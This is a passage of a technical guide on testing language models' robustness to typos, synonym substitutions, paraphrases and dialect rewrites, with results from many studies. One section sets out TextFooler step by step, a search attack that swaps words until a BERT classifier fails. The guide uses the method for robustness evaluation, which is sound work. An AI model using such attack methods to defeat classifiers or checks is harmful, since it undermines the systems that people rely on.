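Uniform random noise gives every character the same chance of changing into any other, but people's errors depend on the keyboard, on how words sound and on which spelling rules they know. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, established a common way to compare synthetic errors with natural ones. They added errors to French, German and Czech transcripts of TED talks and had several systems translate the results into English. The synthetic errors included swapping two letters in every word of at least four letters and replacing one letter in every word with one from a neighbouring key. For the natural errors, they collected misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and language learners' essays, and replaced every word for which they had a misspelling.

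The table gives the BLEU scores of one of their systems. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and higher is better.

| Source language | Clean | Swap | Adjacent key | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 42.5 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| German | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Czech | 26.0 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 10.2 |

The table doesn't show whether natural misspellings or adjacent-key errors do more harm per error. Natural misspellings look milder, but the collected ones covered only 40 to 51% of the words in the test data, whereas the adjacent-key errors affected every word.

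In the training experiments, a French system trained on adjacent-key errors scored 38.9 on text with such errors but only 16.9 on text with natural errors. Training on natural errors raised the latter score to 36.0. When Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the natural German errors, 34% were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters. None of their synthetic operators was designed to produce either kind. However, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) later used the same benchmark and found that synthetic training noise helped considerably when the test text contained many natural misspellings.

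Zhao and colleagues tested whether their typos look natural by showing people sentences with either MulTypo errors or random errors of the same four types (replacement, insertion, deletion and swap). In English, people judged an average of 10.0 out of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 random ones. MulTypo did significantly better in 11 of the 12 languages. The exception was Arabic, where it averaged 6.0 and random errors averaged 6.6.

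More natural typos also lowered scores less. Zhao and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on mathematics problems in four languages, with typos in 40% of words. It scored 42.7 with MulTypo's simulated typos, 36.2 with corrections from Wikipedia's edit history applied in reverse, and 26.0 with random errors. Across all tasks and typo rates, MulTypo lowered scores the least in 12 of 15 comparisons. The Wikipedia edits may have done more harm than the simulated typos because some of them replace a word with one that has a different meaning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic typos better because their training data contained similar ones, but they did not test this.

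The effect of typos also depends on the language. With typos in 10% of words, the Gemma models' average score fell by 11.9% in Russian, 10.6% in Bengali and 1.5% in German, but rose by 2.0% in English. A tester therefore can't assume that English results hold in other languages. MulTypo does not cover Chinese, because people usually type Chinese characters through a phonetic system such as Pinyin. A realistic Chinese test would have to imitate people mistyping a Pinyin syllable or picking the wrong character from the list of suggestions.

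### How much current models lose

LANTERN covers open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Kodavali and Singh edited 10, 30 or 50% of the words in each question by adding typos, duplicating a letter or removing one. Average MMLU accuracy across the 12 models was 59.4% on unedited questions, and the edits lowered it by the following number of percentage points.

| Edit | 10% of words | 50% of words |
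|---|---|---|
| Typo | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Removed letter | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Duplicated letter | 0.8 | 2.7 |

Repeating the MMLU edits with three random seeds gave standard deviations of about 0.5 to 1 point, so for any one model, the losses at 10% are not much larger than the noise. Phi-3.5-mini lost the most, dropping 10.6 points when half the words had typos. Kodavali and Singh attribute this to its synthetic, heavily filtered training data, but this is a guess because they didn't compare versions of the model trained on different data.

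Two of LANTERN's other results need careful interpretation. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options, typos had no consistent effect. Most of the models scored between 24% and 33% on the clean questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, typos appeared to triple the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B, from 7.4% to 22.2%. The clean score was lower than guessing would produce, so a fault in how the software prompted the model or read its answers is a more likely explanation than the resilience Kodavali and Singh describe.

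Zhu and colleagues found much larger losses at the same nominal rate. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on reading, common-sense and mathematics questions, changing one character in 10% of words. Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean GSM8K problems, 70.6% with adjacent-key errors and 56.9% with swaps. Inserting fillers such as "um" barely lowered its score, to 84.0%. Both studies include the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 1.8 points on MMLU in LANTERN but 11.1 points on yes/no reading questions in Zhu and colleagues' test. The benchmarks differ, and LANTERN did not alter the answer options, but neither study shows which difference explains the gap.

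Larger commercial models also lose accuracy. Adjacent-key errors lowered the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Zhu and colleagues' four benchmarks from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning set to high. The samples were small (n = 100), so the difference between the two settings is uncertain, but there is no sign that extra reasoning repaired the typos. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) reports drops under most types of noise for GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. None of these studies includes a model released in the second half of 2026, so the effect of typos on the newest models is unknown.

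Spacing and casing tend to do less harm than misspelling. In Tran's tests on school science questions, realistic typos lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, repeated letters by 1.9 and doubled spaces by 0.3. Individual answers still changed. One model switched from trees to aluminium when asked "Which isss aaaa renewable resource?" In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 open models on sorting short requests, such as "Set an alarm for 7am", by purpose. Typos again did the most harm, while lower-casing and removing punctuation made little difference. They used only one random seed, so small differences between models are unreliable. Padding, however, had a large effect on Llama 3.1 8B in *Brittlebench*.

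### Why typos do harm

One possible cause is that the pieces of a broken word are rare. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "asssembly" is split into "ass" and "sembly", and "sembly" may have appeared too rarely in the training data for a model to learn what it means.

Splitting a word into unusual pieces does not necessarily hurt a model's performance. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested models on correctly spelled text split into single characters. Models with instruction training could handle this input, but models without it could not write coherent replies. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that models internally rebuild words from their characters and that their later reasoning depends on the rebuilt words. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that wrong letters make this rebuilding harder.

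The tokenizer affects how much accuracy a model loses to spelling errors. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models that differed only in their tokenizers. English spelling errors lowered accuracy by 6% in relative terms with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer and by 24% with Mistral's Tekken. The loss with GPT-2's tokenizer was 8% in English and 30% in Turkish. Rare tokens can't fully explain these losses, because ByT5's tokenizer never breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces and the model using it still lost accuracy in every language tested.

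Zhu and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism, in which the fragments of a misspelt word attract too much of a language model's attention. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each token draws on the others. Across 4,160 cases, the degree of fragmentation was the best single predictor of whether a right answer became wrong. Reducing attention to the fragments made accuracy worse, by up to 31 points, so the models evidently need them to work out the intended word. Restoring both the clean attention pattern and the clean token content recovered 45 to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the four models, with 100 questions per condition. For the fourth, Qwen, the estimate was too uncertain to interpret.

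The attempt to separate fragmentation from prompt length is less convincing. On 500 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% with harmless padding words and 64.2% with adjacent-key errors that added the same number of tokens, a difference of ten problems. With swaps, which caused just as much fragmentation, it scored 68.2%, higher than with padding. The loss from adjacent-key errors also varied widely across the paper's experiments, even with the same model, benchmark and error rate. It was about 18 points in the main test, 5 in this one and 38 in a smaller experiment. Fragmentation plausibly drives the loss, but the size of its effect is poorly established.

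Chan and colleagues traced how errors spread through six small models. In GPT-2, adjacent-key errors in 30% of characters changed the generated text slightly less than random replacements did (0.80 against 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1), but raised the negative log-likelihood by almost as much. Both kinds of error also left the internal representations less similar to the clean ones than word substitutions or shuffled tokens did. This comparison is hard to interpret because a typo changes the number of tokens, so the software compares positions that no longer hold the same word. The experiment that restored individual attention heads required equal token counts, so it covered token substitution and shuffling but not typos, and doesn't show which heads a typo disrupts.

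*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) examines components that become active when the input contains typos. It reports that neurons in the early and late layers help repair a typo from nearby text, while neurons in the middle layers use the wider context. The same components help models understand text without typos, so the repair seems to rely on general language processing rather than a separate spelling corrector.

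## Build word substitutions and paraphrases

A reader can usually recover the intended word from a typo, but a word substitution removes the original word, so the text keeps its meaning only if the new word means the same thing in that sentence. Software takes replacement words from three main sources, and each tends to fail in a different way.

### Sources of replacement words

WordNet is a hand-built database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense. When a substitution from WordNet fails, it is usually because the synonym matches the wrong sense of the original word. For example, "staff" is in one set with "faculty" (the teachers at a school) and in another with "stave" (the lines on which people write music). A program that doesn't work out which sense of "staff" a hotel review uses can replace it with either word.

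Another source of substitutes is a set of word vectors, in which words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. The program replaces a word with one of its nearest neighbours. Opposites also occur in similar contexts, so a replacement can reverse the meaning. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive".

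Counter-fitting, their remedy, moves the existing vectors with the help of known synonyms and antonyms. Let d be one minus the cosine similarity of two vectors, so that d is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. With A the antonym pairs, S the synonym pairs, N the pairs that were close neighbours at the start, v the old vectors and v′ the new ones, the method minimises

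$$\sum_{(u,w)\in A}\max(0,\,1-d(v'_u,v'_w)) \;+\; \sum_{(u,w)\in S} d(v'_u,v'_w) \;+\; \sum_{(i,j)\in N}\max(0,\,d(v'_i,v'_j)-d(v_i,v_j)).$$

The first sum pushes antonyms apart, the second pulls synonyms together, and the third keeps words that started close together from moving apart. With 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, the correlation between GloVe's similarities and people's ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58.

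After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" became "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". Both antonyms are gone, but "afford" is a verb and "overpriced" adds a criticism. Loosely related words also remain, such as "London" and "BBC" among the neighbours of "British". A follow-up, *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), addresses another weakness of counter-fitting, which moves each pair of words without considering how they relate to the rest of the vocabulary.

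The third source is masked language models such as BERT, which learn by filling in hidden words. The program hides a word and takes the model's suggestions. These fit the grammar and the context, but they don't necessarily mean the same as the hidden word. "Friendly", "busy" and "there" all fit "The staff were not ___", but each gives the sentence a different meaning.

### Edits that need no synonyms

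Inflection changes alter the form of a word, such as its tense or number. In a robustness test in *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) treat changes of word form as preserving meaning, except that a change of grammatical number should alter the model's predictions. The tester has to decide which changes are safe for the task. Turning "room" into "rooms" doesn't affect an opinion of the staff, but it matters if the question is how many rooms the guest booked.

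Stop-word deletion removes very common words such as "the" and "of". Many standard stop lists also contain "not", so a tester who deletes from an unedited list will reverse the correct label for some texts. Confusable-word edits replace a word with one that is easily mistaken for it, such as "where" for "were". Readers can usually tell which word was intended, but the wrong word sometimes makes sense too.

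The table shows possible results of each method on the hotel review.

| Method | Edited words | Correct label | Usable in an invariance test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | the stave were not helpful | Unclear | No, wrong sense |
| Word vectors | the staff were not unhelpful | No longer negative | No, antonym |
| Counter-fitted vectors | the staff were not useful | Negative | Yes, though slightly odd |
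| Masked language model | the staff were not busy | Unclear | No, different meaning |
| Masked language model | the staff were not friendly | Negative | Only if the test requires the same answer and not the same meaning |
| Inflection | the staff was not helpful | Negative | Yes |
| Stop-word deletion | Room was clean but staff were not helpful | Negative | Yes |
| Stop-word deletion | the staff were helpful | Positive | No, negation lost |
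| Confusable words | the staff where not helpful | Negative | Yes |
| Confusable words | the stuff were not helpful | Unclear | No, the complaint may be about objects |

Word-level edits need more checking than layout edits. In Tran's catalogue, an LLM judge ruled that every formatting and padding edit it examined kept the original meaning, but it reached that verdict only 74% of the time for the word-level family, which also includes typos and split words.

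### TextFooler, a searched substitution

The methods so far produce candidates, and a tester can choose among them at random. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, instead searches for the replacements that make a particular classifier fail. It needs only the classifier's output probabilities, and it works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the predicted label, add the rise in the new label's probability.
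2. Rank the words by this score and remove stop words from the list.
3. For the top word, take up to 50 neighbours from counter-fitted vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and keep those with the same part of speech.
4. Put each candidate into the text, and discard it if a sentence-embedding model gives the new text too low a similarity score.
5. If any remaining candidate changes the predicted label, choose the one with the highest similarity score and stop.
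6. Otherwise, keep the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and go on to the next word.

The attack fails if it runs out of words to replace. On 1,000 short film reviews, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing 16.7% of the words and querying the model an average of 166 times per review. On news topics, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5%, but the attack replaced 22.0% of the words and the average similarity score was only 0.57.

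Anyone reimplementing the method should decide which text to compare the edited text with in step 4, because Jin and colleagues' paper is inconsistent. Its prose describes a comparison with the original, while its pseudocode uses the text as edited so far. Under the second rule, several small changes can add up to a large one without any comparison failing. Comparing with the original every time avoids this.

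### Why a search favours invalid edits

In the hotel review, TextFooler would skip "not" because it is a stop word, and would probably start by replacing "helpful". Suppose "useful" leaves the prediction negative, but "essential" makes it positive. The search then returns "the staff were not essential" and records a success. Few readers would call that sentence a complaint, so the positive prediction may be correct.

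This happens because the search keeps any edit that changes the prediction, and an edit that changes the correct label is very likely to do that. Suppose 5 of the search's 50 candidate edits change the correct label, which makes them invalid. A good classifier wrongly changes its prediction on 2% of the 45 valid edits and rightly changes it on 80% of the 5 invalid ones. On average, 0.9 valid edits and 4 invalid edits change the prediction, so invalid edits make up 10% of the candidates but about 82% of the apparent successes.

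More generally, if q is the share of invalid candidates, a the rate at which the prediction changes on them, and b the rate at which it changes on valid ones, the invalid share of the successes is

$$\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)b}.$$

As the classifier improves, b approaches zero and this share approaches 100%. The similarity filter helps only if it removes edits that change the label. A tester therefore has to check the texts the search returned rather than a random sample of its candidates, which would look much better.

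In *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) tested how far such attacks depend on unnatural text. They trained a detector to recognise edited texts and allowed only edits that it classed as natural. On short film reviews, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 80.5% to 35.2%. The rate for BERT-Attack, which takes its replacements from a masked language model, fell from 84.7% to 13.9%.

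Some of that fall was inevitable, since any extra constraint gives a search fewer options and the detector had trained on the output of the same attacks. Human ratings of the edited texts are more direct evidence of validity than the fall, because an unnatural text can still keep its label.

The same problem can arise without a search algorithm. *RoParQ* (2025), a set of paraphrased exam questions, includes only questions that a chosen model answered correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. A question whose meaning was accidentally changed by a paraphrase would be especially likely to pass this filter. Even if every paraphrase preserves the meaning, the failure rate on such a set is a poor estimate of the rate on ordinary paraphrases.

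### Ways to paraphrase a whole text

Syntactic rewriting changes the structure of a sentence but keeps most of its words. An early system, SCPN, learned to do this from sentence pairs that software had labelled with their syntactic changes. It could turn the hotel review into "Although the room was clean, the staff were not helpful".

Round-trip translation translates the text into another language and back. The result is often almost identical to the original, but it can lose distinctions that the other language doesn't make. Finnish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", so "She said the room was clean" may come back as "He said the room was clean".

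Most recent tests instead ask a language model to rewrite the text under instructions. There are four common kinds of instruction.

| Kind | Instruction | Acceptable result | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Replace words, keep the structure | The room was tidy but the employees were not helpful | A stronger word, such as "immaculate" |
| Syntactic | Rearrange the sentence, keep the main words | Although the room was clean, the staff were not helpful | A word goes missing |
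| Free | Change both | We got no help from the staff, though the room was clean | An invented detail, such as "we asked twice" |
| Change of register | Make it more polite | The room was clean, but unfortunately the staff were not helpful | A softer complaint: "could have been a little more helpful" |

The last failure matters most when the label is a star rating or a strength of opinion. Paraphrases can also vary in register to match an imagined writer. *Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors* (2025) generates paraphrases for writers of different ages and genders, and has people evaluate them.

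A model asked for one kind of edit may also make others. Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, used separate prompts for word, syntax and paraphrase edits, asking for ten rewrites each time and keeping five distinct ones. One of their syntax edits also replaced "Write" with "Create" and "find" with "calculates". Another turned "the pain of a sore throat" into "the pain of a sore". They removed duplicates but did not check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, a check that would have caught the missing word.

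### A specification for a language-model paraphraser

The tester should send only the task text and request one kind of change per call. This prompt is a reasonable starting point:

> Rewrite the text below. [One instruction from the table.] Keep every fact, number, name, condition and negation, and keep each opinion as strong as it is. Do not answer questions, add explanations or correct mistakes. Copy these strings exactly: [list]. Return only the rewritten text, on one line.

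Each result should then go through five checks:

1. Look for every protected string in the new text.
2. Measure how many words the two texts share, to remove near copies.
3. Use an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, in both directions. "The staff were not helpful" follows from the hotel review, but the review doesn't follow from it, so the rewrite has lost something.
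4. Ask an LLM judge, preferably a different model from the paraphraser, whether the meaning and the correct answer are the same.
5. Have people read a random sample of the accepted texts for each kind of rewrite, and some rejected ones. If the checks discard many sound but unusual paraphrases, the test becomes too easy.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure with GPT-4.1-mini as the paraphraser. For each rewrite, they drew one structural tip, such as reordering the clauses, or one of seven tones, such as formal or casual. They rejected a rewrite if the words it shared with the original made up 80% or more of the shorter text. They then checked the remaining rewrites with an LLM judge and a two-way entailment test with a threshold of 0.75. Five people examined about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdicts in 92.4% to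 98.0% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

The overlap limit doesn't suit syntactic paraphrases. "Although the room was clean, the staff were not helpful" is a good paraphrase, but the filter would reject it because it shares nine of its ten words with the original. For these paraphrases, a tester should instead check that the word order has changed. Faghih and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini as both paraphraser and judge, so the judge may have missed errors typical of that model. When they added GPT-5 as a second judge on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, agreement with people rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%.

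Small details of the paraphrasing prompt can damage test items. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each question, avoid negations and complete any sentence fragments. Avoiding negations works for "not helpful", which can become "unhelpful", but is awkward for a question such as "Which of these is not a mammal?" Completing fragments is risky for HellaSwag, one of their six benchmarks, where each item is the start of a passage and the task is to choose the continuation. If the paraphrase completes the passage, there may be no option that fits.

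A tester should paraphrase all of a question's answer options or none of them, and keep their order fixed. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that paraphrasing only the correct option inflates scores by 5 to 9 points. It also proposes a scoring method that uses the best-scoring paraphrase of each option.

### When the paraphrase is easier than the original

A language model tends to paraphrase unclear or unconventional text into clear, conventional prose. It may rewrite "room clean, staff not v helpful tbh" as "The room was clean, but the staff were not very helpful." This preserves the meaning but removes the abbreviations and adds the missing verbs. The new text may be easier to classify, so a classifier's score can rise even if the classifier is sensitive to wording.

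The change in score after paraphrasing therefore combines at least three effects, which can cancel out: a loss from unfamiliar wording, a gain from clearer text, and errors from paraphrases that changed the answer. With public benchmarks, a model may also have seen the original wording in training, which makes the original easier. Lunardi and colleagues found a hint of this, with more models losing accuracy on older benchmarks, but the correlation was not significant and was based on only six benchmarks.

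A tester can estimate the effect of tidying by adding a third version of each item, in which the paraphrasing model corrects spelling and grammar but keeps the wording. Suppose a classifier scores 80% on the originals, 84% on the corrected texts and 81% on the paraphrases. The new wording lowers the score by three points relative to the corrected texts, but comparing the paraphrases only with the originals would suggest a gain of one point. Comparing two paraphrases by the same model also helps, since both are likely to be tidy.

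### What recent tests found

Most recent studies report that models score modestly lower on paraphrased text. Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad exam, 28 models scored higher on the original wording than on a typical mix of originals and paraphrases, 5 scored about the same and 1 scored lower. These counts show the direction of the effect but not its size, because even a small loss is detectable with thousands of questions. The models' ranking barely changed on any benchmark.

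Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on questions that require a written answer. On GSM8K, every model was less accurate on average across all versions of a question than on the original, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, eight models lost accuracy and five gained up to 2.9 points. Tidier wording could explain those gains, but so could chance or more familiar phrasing.

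Results elsewhere vary widely:

- *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports losses of 6 to 10 points for two models with 7 billion parameters on school science questions.
- In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on paraphrases, and to 54.5% when the questions referred to their subject indirectly.
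- *Say It Another Way* (2025) found smaller changes. Gemma 3 12B fell from 56.7% to 55.5% on MMLU when the tester controlled the type of paraphrase, and to 54.3% when the paraphraser had a free hand. Gemma 3 4B gained slightly in both cases.
- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) turned symbolic maintenance rules into ordinary language, which is a bigger change than a normal paraphrase. The average loss was 4.3 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing and Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.6.

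Invalid paraphrases probably explain part of the losses, especially for strong models. GSM8K had the lowest human agreement in Faghih and colleagues' check, and a disagreement rate of 7.6% is large compared with a loss of 3 to 6 points. Faghih and colleagues also counted how often the most common result across all versions of a question differed from the result on the original. With GPT-5 as a second judge, this rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For the weakest model, Qwen3 0.6B, it rose from 17.7% to 18.8%. This is consistent with the arithmetic of searched edits, where invalid items matter more when a model makes fewer real errors.

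Individual results were less stable than the averages, but some of the headline figures include changes other than those between right and wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of hard factual questions, Qwen3 1.7B gave more than one kind of result in 47% of the question sets. It answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so most of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and declining to answer.

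To test whether rewording can help a model, Faghih and colleagues also had seven models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six gave more correct answers, but often because they declined fewer questions, while GPT-4o lost 2.5 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 9.2% to 12.3% correct, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1, however, gained 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong answers. These results weakly support the idea that a paraphrase makes the question itself easier.

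Human-written paraphrases would be a better test of tidying, but language models wrote the paraphrases in both of these larger studies, and Lunardi and colleagues leave user-written ones to future work. A tester can collect a small set by asking people who resemble the intended users to reword a random subset of items, and leaving their spelling and style uncorrected. The tester should also have a language model paraphrase the same items, and put both sets through the same checks. If the model being tested scores clearly lower on the human-written set, the model-written paraphrases probably understate its sensitivity to wording.

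## Build dialect transformations

A dialect transformation rewrites a text in the grammar of another variety of the language, such as African American English or Indian English. Toolkits tend to group these edits with errors. For example, Dhole and colleagues describe NL-Augmenter's contents as a mix that includes noise, human mistakes and sociolinguistic variation. Treating a dialect as a noisy form of the standard language is wrong and leads to bad edits and misleading reports.

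Speakers of African American English can leave out "is" or "are", as in "She smart", but only where standard English allows a contraction. Standard English doesn't allow "I know how clean it's", and these speakers keep the "is" in "I know how clean it is". A program that deletes words at random ignores this rule. A dialect transformation can therefore be wrong in a way that a typo can't, because the dialect's speakers may reject it.

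Those speakers regard their grammar as correct, so they have nothing to fix before they post a review. If the hotel classifier misclassifies more reviews in one dialect than in another, one group of guests gets worse service. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) treats dialect failures as this kind of harm. A report should therefore give the gap for each dialect separately, not averaged with the results for typos.

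### How the rules work

Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *VALUE*, wrote rules for 11 features of African American English and applied them to GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. A parser first labels each word's part of speech and its grammatical links to other words. The rule for dropping "is" and "are" then works roughly like this:

1. Find a present-tense "is" or "are".
2. Check that standard English would allow a contraction there.
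3. Leave the verb alone if "not" is attached to it or if it belongs to certain embedded clauses.
4. Otherwise, delete it.

VALUE also replaces words, using 1,988 pairs such as "with" and "wit" that the researchers extracted from tweets and filtered by hand. These replacements are riskier because they can change a sentence's meaning. In a sentence about a church, VALUE changed "right" to "rite", which also means a ceremony.

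*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 50 dialects of English. It has rules for 189 of the 235 grammatical features in eWAVE, an atlas in which linguists record how common each feature is in each variety of English. One rule, for a feature of Singapore English, turns "John was scolded by his boss" into "John give his boss scold". It finds the subject of the passive verb, inserts "give", moves "his boss" before the main verb and puts that verb in its base form. Multi-VALUE leaves out vocabulary because word choice doesn't follow such general rules.

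The software produces a whole dialect by applying the rules one after another, each with a probability taken from the atlas: 100% for obligatory features, 60% for those between obligatory and rare, 30% for rare ones and 0% for absent ones. A sentence where one obligatory feature, two in-between features and one rare feature could apply would receive 2.5 changes on average. Real speakers, by contrast, use more or fewer features depending on the situation.

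Here is what some of the rules do to the hotel review.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plural of a mass noun (Indian English) | The room was clean but the staffs were not helpful | The atlas treats "staff" like "furniture" |
| Dropped "the" (Indian English) | Room was clean but staff were not helpful | Both nouns have "the" |
| Both of these | Room was clean but staffs were not helpful | The rules don't interfere with each other |
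| Negative concord (African American English) | No change | The rule needs an indefinite noun, and "helpful" is an adjective |
| Dropped "is" or "are" (African American English) | No change | The review is in the past tense |

All the edited versions are still negative about the staff. The second is identical to a text that stop-word deletion produced earlier, so a single item may not show whether a test covers dialect or noise. The two kinds of test differ in the rules that generated the whole set. The last two rows show why the transformation rate matters here too. A person had to turn the adjective into a noun to produce "The staff wasn't no help", the dialect version at the start of this report.

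Some features can mislead a reader who doesn't speak the dialect. One Multi-VALUE rule replaces "very" with "too", so "The staff were very friendly" becomes "The staff were too friendly". This is praise in the dialects that have the feature, but sounds like a complaint in standard English. A tester should ask speakers of the dialect for the correct label.

### What native speakers checked

For VALUE, three African American English speakers from Atlanta judged each of 2,556 sentence pairs. The majority accepted 91% to 98% of the changes, depending on the rule, but all three accepted only 58% to 85%. Speakers also helped design the questions. They objected to the word "acceptability" because it recalled a history of outsiders calling their speech improper, so the final version asked whether the words and their order "make sense". A separate ten-point scale recorded how their community would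 receive the sentence, because without it people had been rejecting grammatical sentences that sounded socially awkward.

For Multi-VALUE, 72 speakers of ten dialects judged about 19,000 sentence pairs. Their judgments cover 92 of the 189 rules, and 74 of those were more than 95% accurate. The dialects were unevenly represented, with 29 speakers of Chicano English but only one of urban African American English.

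Even when each rule is highly accurate, a sentence changed by several rules is more likely to contain an error. When Ziems and colleagues applied whole dialects to a set of questions, speakers accepted 82.7% of the changed questions in Chicano English and only 66.1% in Indian English, which has more features. If each change is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a question with eight changes has only a 66% chance of being entirely right. The speakers judged only grammar, so a tester still has to check that the correct answer to each question hasn't changed.

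### The first accuracy gaps

In the VALUE experiments, RoBERTa's accuracy at labelling film reviews was 94.6% in standard English, 92.4% after the transformation and 92.0% on a set that dialect speakers had checked or rewritten. Multi-VALUE tested harder tasks and found larger gaps. The table gives its results for answering questions in a conversation (RoBERTa), turning questions into database queries (T5-3B) and translating into German (NLLB, with 1.3 billion parameters). The tasks are scored on different scales, so only scores in the same row can be compared.

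| Task | Standard American | Chicano | Appalachian | African American | Indian | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.1 | 76.6 | 76.1 | 68.8 |
| Database queries | 75.6 | 73.4 | 69.3 | 66.9 | 66.5 | 64.9 |
| Translation | 42.6 | 40.6 | 37.5 | 34.2 | 29.4 | 25.3 |

These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Anyone who quotes the paper's percentages should also check how they were calculated. The paper gets the 18.9% loss for Singapore English in the conversation task by dividing the difference between the scores by the dialect score. Dividing by the standard score, as is usual, gives 15.9%.

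In one comparison, synthetic text made the performance gap look slightly too large. RoBERTa scored 76.1 on synthetic Indian English questions and 77.7 on the version that speakers had corrected. Ziems and colleagues suggest that the rules produce dialect features more densely than some speakers do. However, the speakers started from the software's output, so their version may still resemble that output more than their own writing would.

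### Other sources of dialect text

| Source | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Testers can isolate each feature | Parser errors, unnatural density, little or no dialect vocabulary |
| Translation by speakers | Includes vocabulary and idiom | Slow, and the meaning may drift |
| Naturally occurring text | Shows real usage | Usually has no standard version to compare with |
| Language model | Cheap and fluent | Stereotypes, missing features, invented details |

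**Translation by speakers** gives matched pairs without the limits of a rule set, but it needs as much checking as any other source. For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026), people from six regions rewrote 400 test items in their own dialects. Reviewers judged that 72.1% of the 2,400 rewrites fully kept the meaning, 21.4% partly kept it and 6.5% did not. They rated only 58.4% as fully authentic.

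**Naturally occurring text** avoids these problems, but the groups being compared may differ in topic or length as well as dialect. This affects benchmarks such as BESSTIE, which *DiaLLM* (2026) uses to test sentiment and sarcasm detection in British, Indian and Australian English. One solution is to start from real dialect text and have people write standard versions, as the ParallelAAVE dataset does with tweets in African American English. Dialect labels also need checking. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, warn that three "dialects" in an Arabic benchmark overlap heavily with Modern Standard Arabic. Leaving them out lowered the average dialect score by one to two points.

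**A language model** asked to write like a member of some group may add slang or change the tone without changing the grammar. In the VALUE study, a style-transfer system built on GPT-2 turned "absurdly suspicious" into "weird as hell", removed a person's name and invented details. In the examples the researchers compared, it also missed features that VALUE's rules had inserted, such as negative concord. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that even Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, struggled to identify and generate dialects. A prompt should therefore name the features to use rather than the group, and speakers of the dialect should read the results.

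Models may be more reliable at translating dialect into standard English than the reverse. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (2025) describes a manual check of over 500 such translations, which found no invented content. But the dialect questions came from Multi-VALUE, and real ones may be harder to translate. As with paraphrases, the model may also tidy the text, which would exaggerate the dialect gap.

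### What recent benchmarks found

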